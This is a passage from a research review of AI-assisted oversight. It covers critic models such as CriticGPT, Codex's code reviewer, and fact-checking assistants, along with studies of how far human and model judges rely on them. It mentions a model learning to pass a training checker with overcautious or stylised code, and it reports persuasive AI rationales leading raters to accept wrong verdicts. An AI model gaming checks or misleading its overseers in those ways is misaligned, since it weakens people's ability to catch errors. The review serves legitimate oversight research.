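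In an early trial, labellers reported 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. Adding quotations from the text to support each critique saved a little under a minute but did not lead labellers to report more flaws. Simply highlighting the longest string of words shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

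### Later studies

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques in the 2022 experiments, so today's models should help people more. However, no one seems to have published a repeat of the planted-flaw experiment with a current model, and the closest recent studies are small.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks summaries of medical documents. An AI judge, GPT-5-mini, scores each sentence. The system then puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on important source sentences that are probably missing from the summary. A flag shows a clinician where to look but doesn't explain why, so it gives less information than a written critique.

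Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents. The experimenters randomly chose which documents came with flags. The clinicians highlighted important content that the summary had left out, then edited the summary.

The paper's main result is that coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the system's flags, with no increase in review time. But this measure counts an omission as covered if the system flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlights covered 50.4% of omissions without flags and 60.3% with them. If the flags had no effect, a gain at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time, so this is at most weak evidence that flags helped clinicians find omissions.

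The edited summaries are less encouraging. GPT-5 rechecked 70 of them and found that editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the clinician had seen flags. Clinicians also edited flagged and unflagged invented sentences at similar rates. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, which left little room for flags to help.

The flags were also noisy. Clinicians saw about 25 blue flags per review, and only 17.7% pointed to what the study counted as a true omission, compared with 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights. GPT-5 decided what counted as an omission, using a human-written reference summary, so the low figure for clinicians may partly reflect their disagreement with GPT-5 about what matters. Saunders and colleagues had the same difficulty four years earlier, when their labellers agreed only about 75% of the time on which critique was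 more helpful.

A study of Wikipedia editors had a clearer result. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), eight experienced editors looked for claims in an article that conflict with the rest of Wikipedia. They spent 30 minutes on one article with a browser extension that highlights likely conflicts, and 30 minutes on a different article without it. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension. The sample is small, but the comparison is demanding because the editors could use search engines and chatbots in the session without the extension. The extension could also point out conflicts that editors would otherwise miss, since no editor can check an article against all of Wikipedia in half an hour.

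Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, measured the benefit of critiques separately from the benefit of seeing AI answers. Chinese graduates took a hard English reading test and got 34% of the questions right unaided, 59% after reading two answers from a small Qwen model, and 67% after also reading two AI critiques that compared those answers. On hard mathematics questions with a larger Qwen model, they went from 44% to 69% with the answers and then to 70% with the critiques, a final gain of one question out of 64. Each critique also gave the AI's own choice of answer, so some people may have followed the critic without checking its reasons.

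People may also become more doubtful without doing anything about it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that splits an AI answer about scientific papers into claims and matches each with evidence. The 26 researchers in the study trusted the AI's answers less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. They had little time, and the interface was slow and complicated.

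Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, gave people the same AI judgements and evidence in every condition and changed only the on-screen layout of the source documents. Two-dimensional layouts improved accuracy and reduced workload compared with a plain list. If a study gives one group both a critic and a better display, researchers therefore cannot attribute the whole improvement to the critic.

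### False alarms and missing information

Newer systems can still produce far more objections than a person would want to read. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 clinical notes that commercial AI products had written from consultations. AI searches proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and only 618 survived. On average, each note had about ten serious-looking objections, of which roughly one held up. The refuting models were told to reject whatever they defensibly could, so they may have rejected some real errors.

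People checking without AI raise false alarms too, so it is unfair to compare a critic's false alarms with zero. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in short AI summaries, and only 24% passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly more than half. The researchers suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the source marked it as wrong. A critic that points to the right line of the source could prevent this mistake.

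It can also be hard to tell which reports are false. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people adjudicate cases where models and earlier human annotators disagreed about whether a text was faithful to its source. The models had caught some subtle inconsistencies that several expert annotators had missed. But the adjudicators often disagreed with each other, partly because they defined hallucination differently.

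Reviewing a scientific paper is harder still, because the critic has no source text to check it against. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Survey respondents valued the reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but criticised them for misreading papers.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems, without human judges. The best system caught 71. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information. OpenAI's critic had been most productive at pointing out omissions, but it could compare each summary with the full text, whereas a critic that has only the document under review must know what should be there.

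## Do critiques help people find bugs in code?

Two years after the summarisation experiment, McAleese and colleagues chose code for OpenAI's next large test of critics. One reason was that people can often settle a claim about a program by running it, whereas they can disagree about whether a summary should mention a detail. Another was that many people use ChatGPT to write programs, and buggy code can do real damage.

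The people in the experiment were contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the main language of the programs.

### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

To create the training data, a contractor took a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, and edited the code to put in a subtle bug. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. In the paper's illustration, a user wants a function that makes a list of n lists. The first line below comes from ChatGPT's answer and the second is the contractor's replacement:

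```
return [[] for _ in range(n)]
return [[]] * n
```

When n is 3, both lines return `[[], [], []]`, so a quick test shows no difference. But the second line creates a single list and refers to it three times, so if the program later adds a name to the first list, the name appears in all three.

The contractor also had to test the bug on an existing critic, and try a trickier bug if the critic caught it in all three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler. OpenAI replaced this critic twice during the project, so many of the later bugs were ones that an early version of CriticGPT tended to miss.

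Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug, without labels showing who wrote them. The contractor rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed another serious problem, invented a problem or nitpicked, and then ranked the four overall. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, though they occasionally preferred a model's.

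OpenAI then trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with RLHF, much as it had trained ChatGPT.

### Why known bugs make better training data

Suppose a contractor is comparing two critiques of unaltered code. One is a warning that a library function fails on certain inputs, but the contractor doesn't know the library. The other is clearly written but omits a serious bug that the contractor has also missed. The contractor may well choose the second, which would train the critic to write clearly about unimportant things.

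A recorded bug gives the contractor something definite to look for. Contractors agreed with each other much more often about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. Inserting bugs also avoids spending money on answers with no serious faults, which are of little use for training a critic. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated evaluations by GPT-4, on both natural and inserted bugs.

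The disadvantage of training on bugs that contractors insert is that the critic learns about the bugs they think of. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT often left out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT when prompted for a critique, although it made fewer false claims.

### Searching for a longer critique

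A search procedure recovered much of this loss. Each of CriticGPT's critiques consists of *highlights*, which are quotations from the code, with a comment after each. The search makes the critic begin a highlight and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic add another highlight to each, and repeats. The first round produces four critiques and the next three rounds produce eight each, for a total of 28. The search then picks the critique with the highest value of

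reward model score + length modifier × number of highlights.

Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward model score of 1.0, and one with five highlights scores 0.4. Adding a length modifier of 0.1 per highlight ranks the short critique higher, at 1.2 to 0.9, while a modifier of 0.3 ranks the long one higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. A developer can therefore trade precision for recall by changing one number, without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT produced four highlights on average.

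McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of human feedback at each setting and train a model on it, which they considered too expensive.

### What the contractors gained

CriticGPT and ChatGPT each caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, who took a median of about 50 minutes to review each answer and could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked the necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers think it would surely be possible to find people who outperform the models, so the result applies to typical paid reviewers.

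In the assisted condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they were no more comprehensive but had fewer false alarms and nitpicks. CriticGPT found most of the problems, and the contractors helped mainly by removing its bad comments.

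This filtering helped the teams reach a combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy on natural bugs that CriticGPT could not reach alone at any of the length settings tried. CriticGPT's critique of the file-access function gives an example of what needed filtering. Besides the two real security flaws, it complained that the function opened files only for reading, and that printing an error message might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues say it overstated the severity of these other issues.

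The paper's best-known figure, 63%, is correct for two different comparisons. In the paper's abstract, it is how often raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones on code with natural bugs. In OpenAI's announcement, it is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. A table in the paper's appendix gives the rates for CriticGPT as 62.8% against unassisted people and 62.7% against ChatGPT. On inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's more than 80% of the time.

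Raters preferred critiques written by people with CriticGPT's help to those written by unassisted people 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to those of unassisted people 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. There is therefore no sign here that adding a person made critiques more appealing to raters, even if it made them more accurate.

All these percentages also measure which critique a rater preferred. McAleese and colleagues tested more directly whether critiques help people find bugs, using difficult programming problems with automatic tests. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running any code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to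 find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure.

### Reviewers who stopped looking elsewhere

An independent experiment from the same year found no improvement. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) put 48 faults into 12 small programs and asked 29 developers to review some of the programs, either from scratch or starting from a review written by GPT-4.

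Developers found a median of 50% of the inserted faults both with and without GPT-4's reviews. The reviews listed 42% of the faults on average, so the developers who had them found few beyond those. These developers reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They also took longer on average, 56 minutes instead of 42, though this difference could be due to chance.

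Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews seem to have focused on the lines it had mentioned. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked alone. In a third condition, developers received a supposedly automatic review that listed every inserted fault. They usually kept the whole list but saved no time, because they still had to understand and check each comment.

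The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition. The paper's regression is consistent with GPT-4's help halving a developer's odds of finding a given fault or doubling them. Most of the faults concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or an overlong function, whereas OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs they considered severe. Even so, both experiments suggest that people who start from a critic's list tend to edit it and add little. If so, a critic that misses many faults may not help anyone. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers look at the code themselves before they see the AI's comments.

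### Errors in "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

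The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it does not show that critiques made people four times better at finding errors. Suppose that CriticGPT flagged 25 answers out of 100. Reviewers would then mark down six of them, as many as if they had rated all 100 again without a critic. The critic would have saved them three-quarters of the work but uncovered no additional errors. If it flagged 80 answers, reviewers would mark down about 19, which is about 13 more than without a critic.

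Some reviewers may also have marked down good answers because a critique persuaded them. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing problems a model had invented. A better test would have a second group rate the same flagged answers without critiques. If that group also marked down 24%, CriticGPT would be good at choosing which answers to recheck, but the critiques themselves would have added little. If it marked down only 6%, the critiques must have changed people's minds, and an expert would have to check whether the critiques were right.

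The result at least supports using critics to decide what people should look at first. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques had high reward model scores, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer false ones.

### OpenAI's reviewer for real projects

CriticGPT read a question and a fairly short piece of code. Professional programmers more often review a *pull request*, a proposed change to an existing program that may have thousands of files. A changed line can be correct in itself and still break something in a file the change does not touch.

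*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automatic code reviewer. It is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Earlier automatic reviewers usually received only the *diff*, a list of the lines that a change adds and removes. OpenAI gave its reviewer the whole repository (all the project's files) and let it run code. With this access, GPT-5 found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training the model specifically for code review improved it further.

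OpenAI chose to sacrifice some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Its rule is that a comment is worth posting when it has a high value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Here C_saved is the cost that the programmer avoids by fixing a real problem, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage done by a wrong one. For example, suppose that fixing a bug now saves two hours, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30. If the comment has an 80% chance of being right, its value in minutes is

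0.8 × 120 − 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 80.

Under these assumptions, the comment is worth posting if it has more than about a 27% chance of being right. For a small bug that would take up only 20 minutes later, the chance must exceed 80%. A correct comment about a typo in someone's private notes can have negative value, because reading it takes more time than the typo would ever waste.

The time needed to check a comment is hard to predict. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalls several Codex comments on her code that she first thought were wrong. She discovered that Codex was right only after about an hour's investigation. If checking takes an hour in the example above, the comment needs a 60% chance of being right to be worth posting. A less patient programmer could also have rejected Codex's correct comments.

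When a critic's output is used to train a model, Trębacz and colleagues prefer an oversensitive checker, since no person has to read its false alarms. The checker can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. They warn against using the same checker for training and deployed review. A model that learns to pass the training checker might write overcautious or stylised code that is harder to review later.

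### Codex reviewing Codex

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and every pull request inside it. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written by itself. The authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

The share of Codex's changes that contain bugs could be higher or lower than 36%, because some comments are wrong and the reviewer misses some bugs and leaves out others it considers too minor. The gap between 46% and 53% is hard to interpret. Comments on Codex's code may be less accurate, but the two groups of pull requests may also contain different kinds of work, and people may care less about improving code they didn't write.

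Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code, though they acknowledge that the samples differ. However, when Codex makes a mistake and fails to recognise it, it leaves no comment, so the number of undetected bugs could rise without changing either percentage.

A more controlled test measured how much computation the reviewer needs. The researchers collected human-confirmed problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found in OpenAI's code. They then varied the reviewer's *inference budget*, the amount of text it could generate, including its reasoning. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems even with a small fraction of the text that Codex had generated to write the code. A bigger budget mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

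This is good evidence for Leike's claim that checking work can take less effort than producing it. But the advantage was smaller for AI-written code. As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people.

The test also favours the reviewer, because it includes only problems that a similar model had already found. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, the earlier reviewer found 40, and the new one finds 30 of those. The new reviewer's recall in the test is 75%, but its recall on the whole program could be as low as 30%. If it also finds ten bugs that the earlier reviewer missed, the test doesn't count them. Trębacz and colleagues say that people would have to check such findings separately.

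They also report that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix. That is closer to what matters than the number of comments programmers act on. But they give no figures, and other improvements at OpenAI could have contributed. However, Trębacz says some people have started to treat a clean review as a sign that code is safe to release.

### When a programmer acts on a comment

A programmer may change code because a comment identifies a bug, or because the suggestion is harmless and making the change is quicker than arguing. Many of OpenAI's programmers use Codex to make the change, which lowers the effort further. A programmer may also agree that a bug is real but leave it for later.

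The change may also fail to fix the bug. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The programmer adds a check for negative numbers, so the function now rejects −3 but still accepts zero. Even after a complete fix, a later edit to another function can bring the bug back.

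Alenezi tested a simple rule that marks a problem as solved once the lines commented on have changed, and never reopens it. In artificial project histories, the rule wrongly marked the problem as solved in 72.9% of the checks where it was still there. These histories included many incomplete and reversed fixes by design, so the figure doesn't show how often programmers make such mistakes.

Studies of public projects show how much the success rate of review comments depends on how success is defined. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion resolved. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations in 300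 projects. They counted a comment as successful only if a related change survived in the final code, and separately counted how often programmers adopted a reviewer's proposed replacement code.

| Source | What counts as success | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 53% | not measured |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 55–73%, depending on the tool | not measured |
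| Zhong and colleagues | A related change to human-written code survives | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The programmer adopts the proposed code | 16.6% | 56.5% |

In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, programmers adopted a smaller share of suggestions from AI reviewers than from human ones, and the gap was almost as wide for suggestions about defects, at 16.7% against 53.7%. But the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions. Multiplying the totals by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones, though programmers had to read far more rejected suggestions from the AI reviewers. Programmers may also be more willing to accept a suggestion from a colleague, whatever its quality.

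Programmers can resolve a high share of a tool's comments because the comments are easy to address. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, programmers resolved 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot and 54.8% of those from Codex. But only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 89% of Codex's. Many of Copilot's were about documentation or alternative ways of writing the code. Its higher resolution rate therefore does not show that it is better at finding bugs.

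Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the programmer had accepted the comment without closing the discussion. In 112, the programmer explained that the supposed problem was deliberate, and in 67 the AI was wrong. These discussions are a small and unusual sample, because only about 7% of the unresolved comments received any reply.

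Whether a project accepts a change is an even weaker measure. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury et al., 2026) found that projects accepted 45% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI, against 68% of those reviewed only by people. This gap is hard to interpret because a good reviewer should stop some changes. Projects may also leave the changes that interest nobody to an AI reviewer, and those would be unlikely to be accepted anyway.

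### Looking for bugs that people later fixed

A better way to measure recall on natural bugs is to start with bugs that programmers have already confirmed and fixed. Researchers trace each bug back to the pull request that introduced it, then ask an AI reviewer to examine that pull request without telling it about the bug.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested AI code reviewers on 174 bugs from 11 open-source Python projects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. A commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A reviewer that makes only sensible remarks about style and misses the bug scores 100% for usefulness and zero for detection. Developers also disagree about which comments are useful. When three expert developers classified 60 comments, agreement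 between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

Newer models do much better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the change went in, and the other half were discovered afterwards. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, including 79.6% of those that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Each review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes.

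The second figure is more relevant to whether a critic can add something, because it covers bugs the original reviewers missed. It also lets us roughly compare the two studies. GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the bugs that had escaped review in Yang and colleagues' test, and 33.7% of the bugs in Pereira and colleagues' test. The projects and instructions differed, so the close match may be partly luck, but the older models' low scores do not seem to be specific to one collection of bugs.

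Claude Opus 4.6, released five months before Opus 5, found 47.7% of the bugs in its first five comments. Much of the newer model's advantage comes from writing longer reviews, as averages across the two groups of bugs show:

| Comments counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First comment only | 36% | 42% |
| First three | 47% | 63% |
| First five | 48% | 72% |
| First ten | 48% | 77% |
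| Average number of comments written | 2.3 | 6.3 |

The newer model is six percentage points better if a programmer reads only the first comment and 24 points better if they read five, but Opus 4.6 rarely wrote that many. The test doesn't count false alarms, and a comment that doesn't match the known bug may describe another real one, so the test can't measure how much of the programmer's time the extra comments would waste. That wasted time could decide whether the longer review is an improvement under OpenAI's cost rule.

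Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further bugs from one large company's private code. A reader could see 46% of the open-source bugs from the changed lines alone, but only 23% of the company's bugs. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider project or a test run. This difference in the types of bugs explained about a fifth of the drop. Models may also have seen some of the open-source projects during training, but could not have seen the private code.

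The models rarely ran code, even when they had access to a whole project. Opus 5 executed code in 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching. Some models also accepted misleading code comments or descriptions of what a change did. Such a description is a kind of rationale, so a critic that trusts it can repeat the mistake it should be looking for.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% reflects how they built the test, though they found a similar balance in the projects' histories. They got the 82.1% by adding the bugs that Opus 5 found to those that people had already caught, without testing the two together. This assumes that programmers would accept every correct comment and still find everything they had found without help. But the developers who started from GPT-4's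 reviews in 2024 found few faults beyond the ones it had listed.

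## Do judges check a critique or defer to it?

A programmer who accepts every correct comment from a reviewer may have checked each one, or may accept whatever the reviewer writes. The difference shows only when a comment is wrong. *Over-reliance* means accepting an assistant's wrong claim and, as a result, judging worse than one would have without help. To measure it, experimenters need to know which claims are wrong and how well similar judges do without help.

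### Google DeepMind's fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured this in people checking facts. The 1,918 sentences they checked came from answers Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. The judges were less specialised people from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research, and they could search the web.

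The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether each claim held and gave a verdict. In the paper's example, it checked a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C. It quoted one source for how much of the vitamin adults need a day (40 mg) and another for how much 100 g of strawberries contain (58.8 mg). It concluded that strawberries are a good source and gave the verdict "accurate".

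This assistant gave verdicts and evidence for true sentences as well as false ones, whereas a pure critic only objects. In both cases, though, the judge has to decide what to do with an AI's case that is well presented but may be wrong.

Working alone, the AI labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. The researchers also ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote.

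Sending those 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people were only about 11 points more accurate than the AI on those sentences, which adds about 30 correct labels. The gain may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

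Jain and colleagues then asked whether the assistant could help people with these low-confidence sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They divided raters into ten groups, with an average of 72 people in each:

- One group worked without help.
- One saw only the AI's search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected.
- Six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence.
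- One saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

Everyone who had help also saw warnings that it could be misleading. The table compares three of the groups.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
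| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row, because the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences and 0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 is about 69.8. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right but only 45% of the time when it was wrong, which is worse than a coin toss. Unaided raters judged most of the sentences the AI got wrong correctly, so the aided raters over-relied on the AI in the strict sense.

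When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and a confidence score, but no reasoning, also did significantly worse than unaided raters. The drop was smaller for raters who saw only the verdict, and could have been due to chance.

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, and they did no significant harm when the AI was wrong. A rater who reads that adults need 40 mg and that the fruit contains 58.8 mg still has to compare the two numbers. The rater may also notice that the second figure is for 100 g, which may be more than a typical portion.

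This doesn't prove that people can resist misleading quotations. The researchers counted the AI as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, but they point out that the quotations behind a wrong verdict may have been sound. Quotations also made raters spend much longer on each sentence, possibly because they followed the links, so some of the benefit may come from the extra effort.

The best display also depends on how reliable the assistant is. At the rates in the table, adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations gains about seven points when the AI is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong, so the addition helps overall only if the AI is right roughly three-quarters of the time or more. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. A developer who tests a display on easy cases could therefore choose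 one that does harm on the hard cases that reach people.

Showing raters two opposing cases removed the over-reliance but didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters, a difference that could be chance. Raters did no better than unaided ones even when the AI's usual verdict was right, so they may have ignored both outputs. They had twice as much to read as any other group, and the model hadn't been trained to argue both sides. Neither output included a rebuttal of the other, which also made this a weak test of the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed.

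### What practice and pay changed

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers reopened the version with quotations to everyone who had taken part. The majority was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which brought the combined system of people and AI to 91.3% accuracy.

The combined system's 91.3% with assisted raters is significantly better than its 89.3% with unaided raters, but many of the assisted raters had also done the task before. In a later round, practised raters without help labelled 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. The combined system then scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. Practice may therefore account for half or more of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

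Raters who have become good at a task have more accuracy to lose by following a mediocre assistant. The more leading help made these practised raters less accurate overall. They got 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences right without help, but 70.0% when they saw the AI's full output with its confidence.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't stop them from over-relying on the AI. Some raters could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. Among those without help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong. But raters with the same bonus who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than raters without help. Since they had a reason to try hard, carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

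### Do people look at the evidence?

If quotations help because people check them, a rationale could do harm by making checking seem unnecessary. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. An AI called each claim true or false and gave its certainty, and participants could open two documents of evidence with a click. They could then use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

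Of the participants who got no explanation from the AI, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. Some people evidently used the explanation as a summary instead of reading the source.

Yet seeing explanations did not significantly change how often participants used the AI's wrong verdicts, which was 35.7% of the time on average. Some said that an explanation had helped them spot a mistake in the AI's logic, particularly when it did not match the documents. Doubtful participants could also ask for more research, which made it easier for them to be cautious than for the raters at Google DeepMind, who were discouraged from skipping sentences. No one judged the claims without the AI, so we can't tell whether participants would have done better alone.

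In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up to the Google DeepMind study, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions that test knowledge, comprehension of long documents, fact-checking and deception detection. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%.

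About two-thirds of the benefit came from questions that the AI had got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. Where its preferred answer was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The researchers call this over-reliance, but on average people given wrong suggestions did no worse than they would have done alone. They tended to fix on the first suggestion instead of using the second to correct it, even when the second was right.

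Sending uncertain cases to people also worked less well than it had at Google DeepMind. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points, far too little for the experiment to distinguish from zero. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. On the tests of deception, the AI's confidence did not predict its mistakes, so it could not be used to choose which cases to send to a person. The participants were not experts, and experts might have added more.

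Opposing cases can help people judge claims more accurately when the two sides answer each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AIs. After consultancy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, and people tended to become more confident whether or not they were right.

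Consultancy can do badly because of how experimenters set it up. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assign each consultant a statement and forbid it to concede. A consultant with a false statement then has to argue for something it might never have said unprompted. A fairer comparison lets the answerer choose and defend its own answer, with and without a critic.

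### When the judge is a model

Elasky and colleagues made that comparison with language models as judges. They used 976 programming contest problems, with solutions marked by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A stronger model wrote each answer, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct.

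In their version of consultancy, the answerer also defended its answer in two speeches. In the other version, the same model also served as a critic, which read the answer, said whether it agreed and why, and then exchanged speeches with the answerer. The critic was free to agree, so it did not have to invent objections to a good answer.

The table shows how often each judge was wrong, and how often the critic itself was wrong about whether the answer was correct.

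| Answerer and critic | Judge | Judge sees answer only | Judge also sees defence | Judge also sees defence and critic | Critic's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 30.3% | 19.3% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 18.1% | 16.9% | 20.3% |
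| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% |

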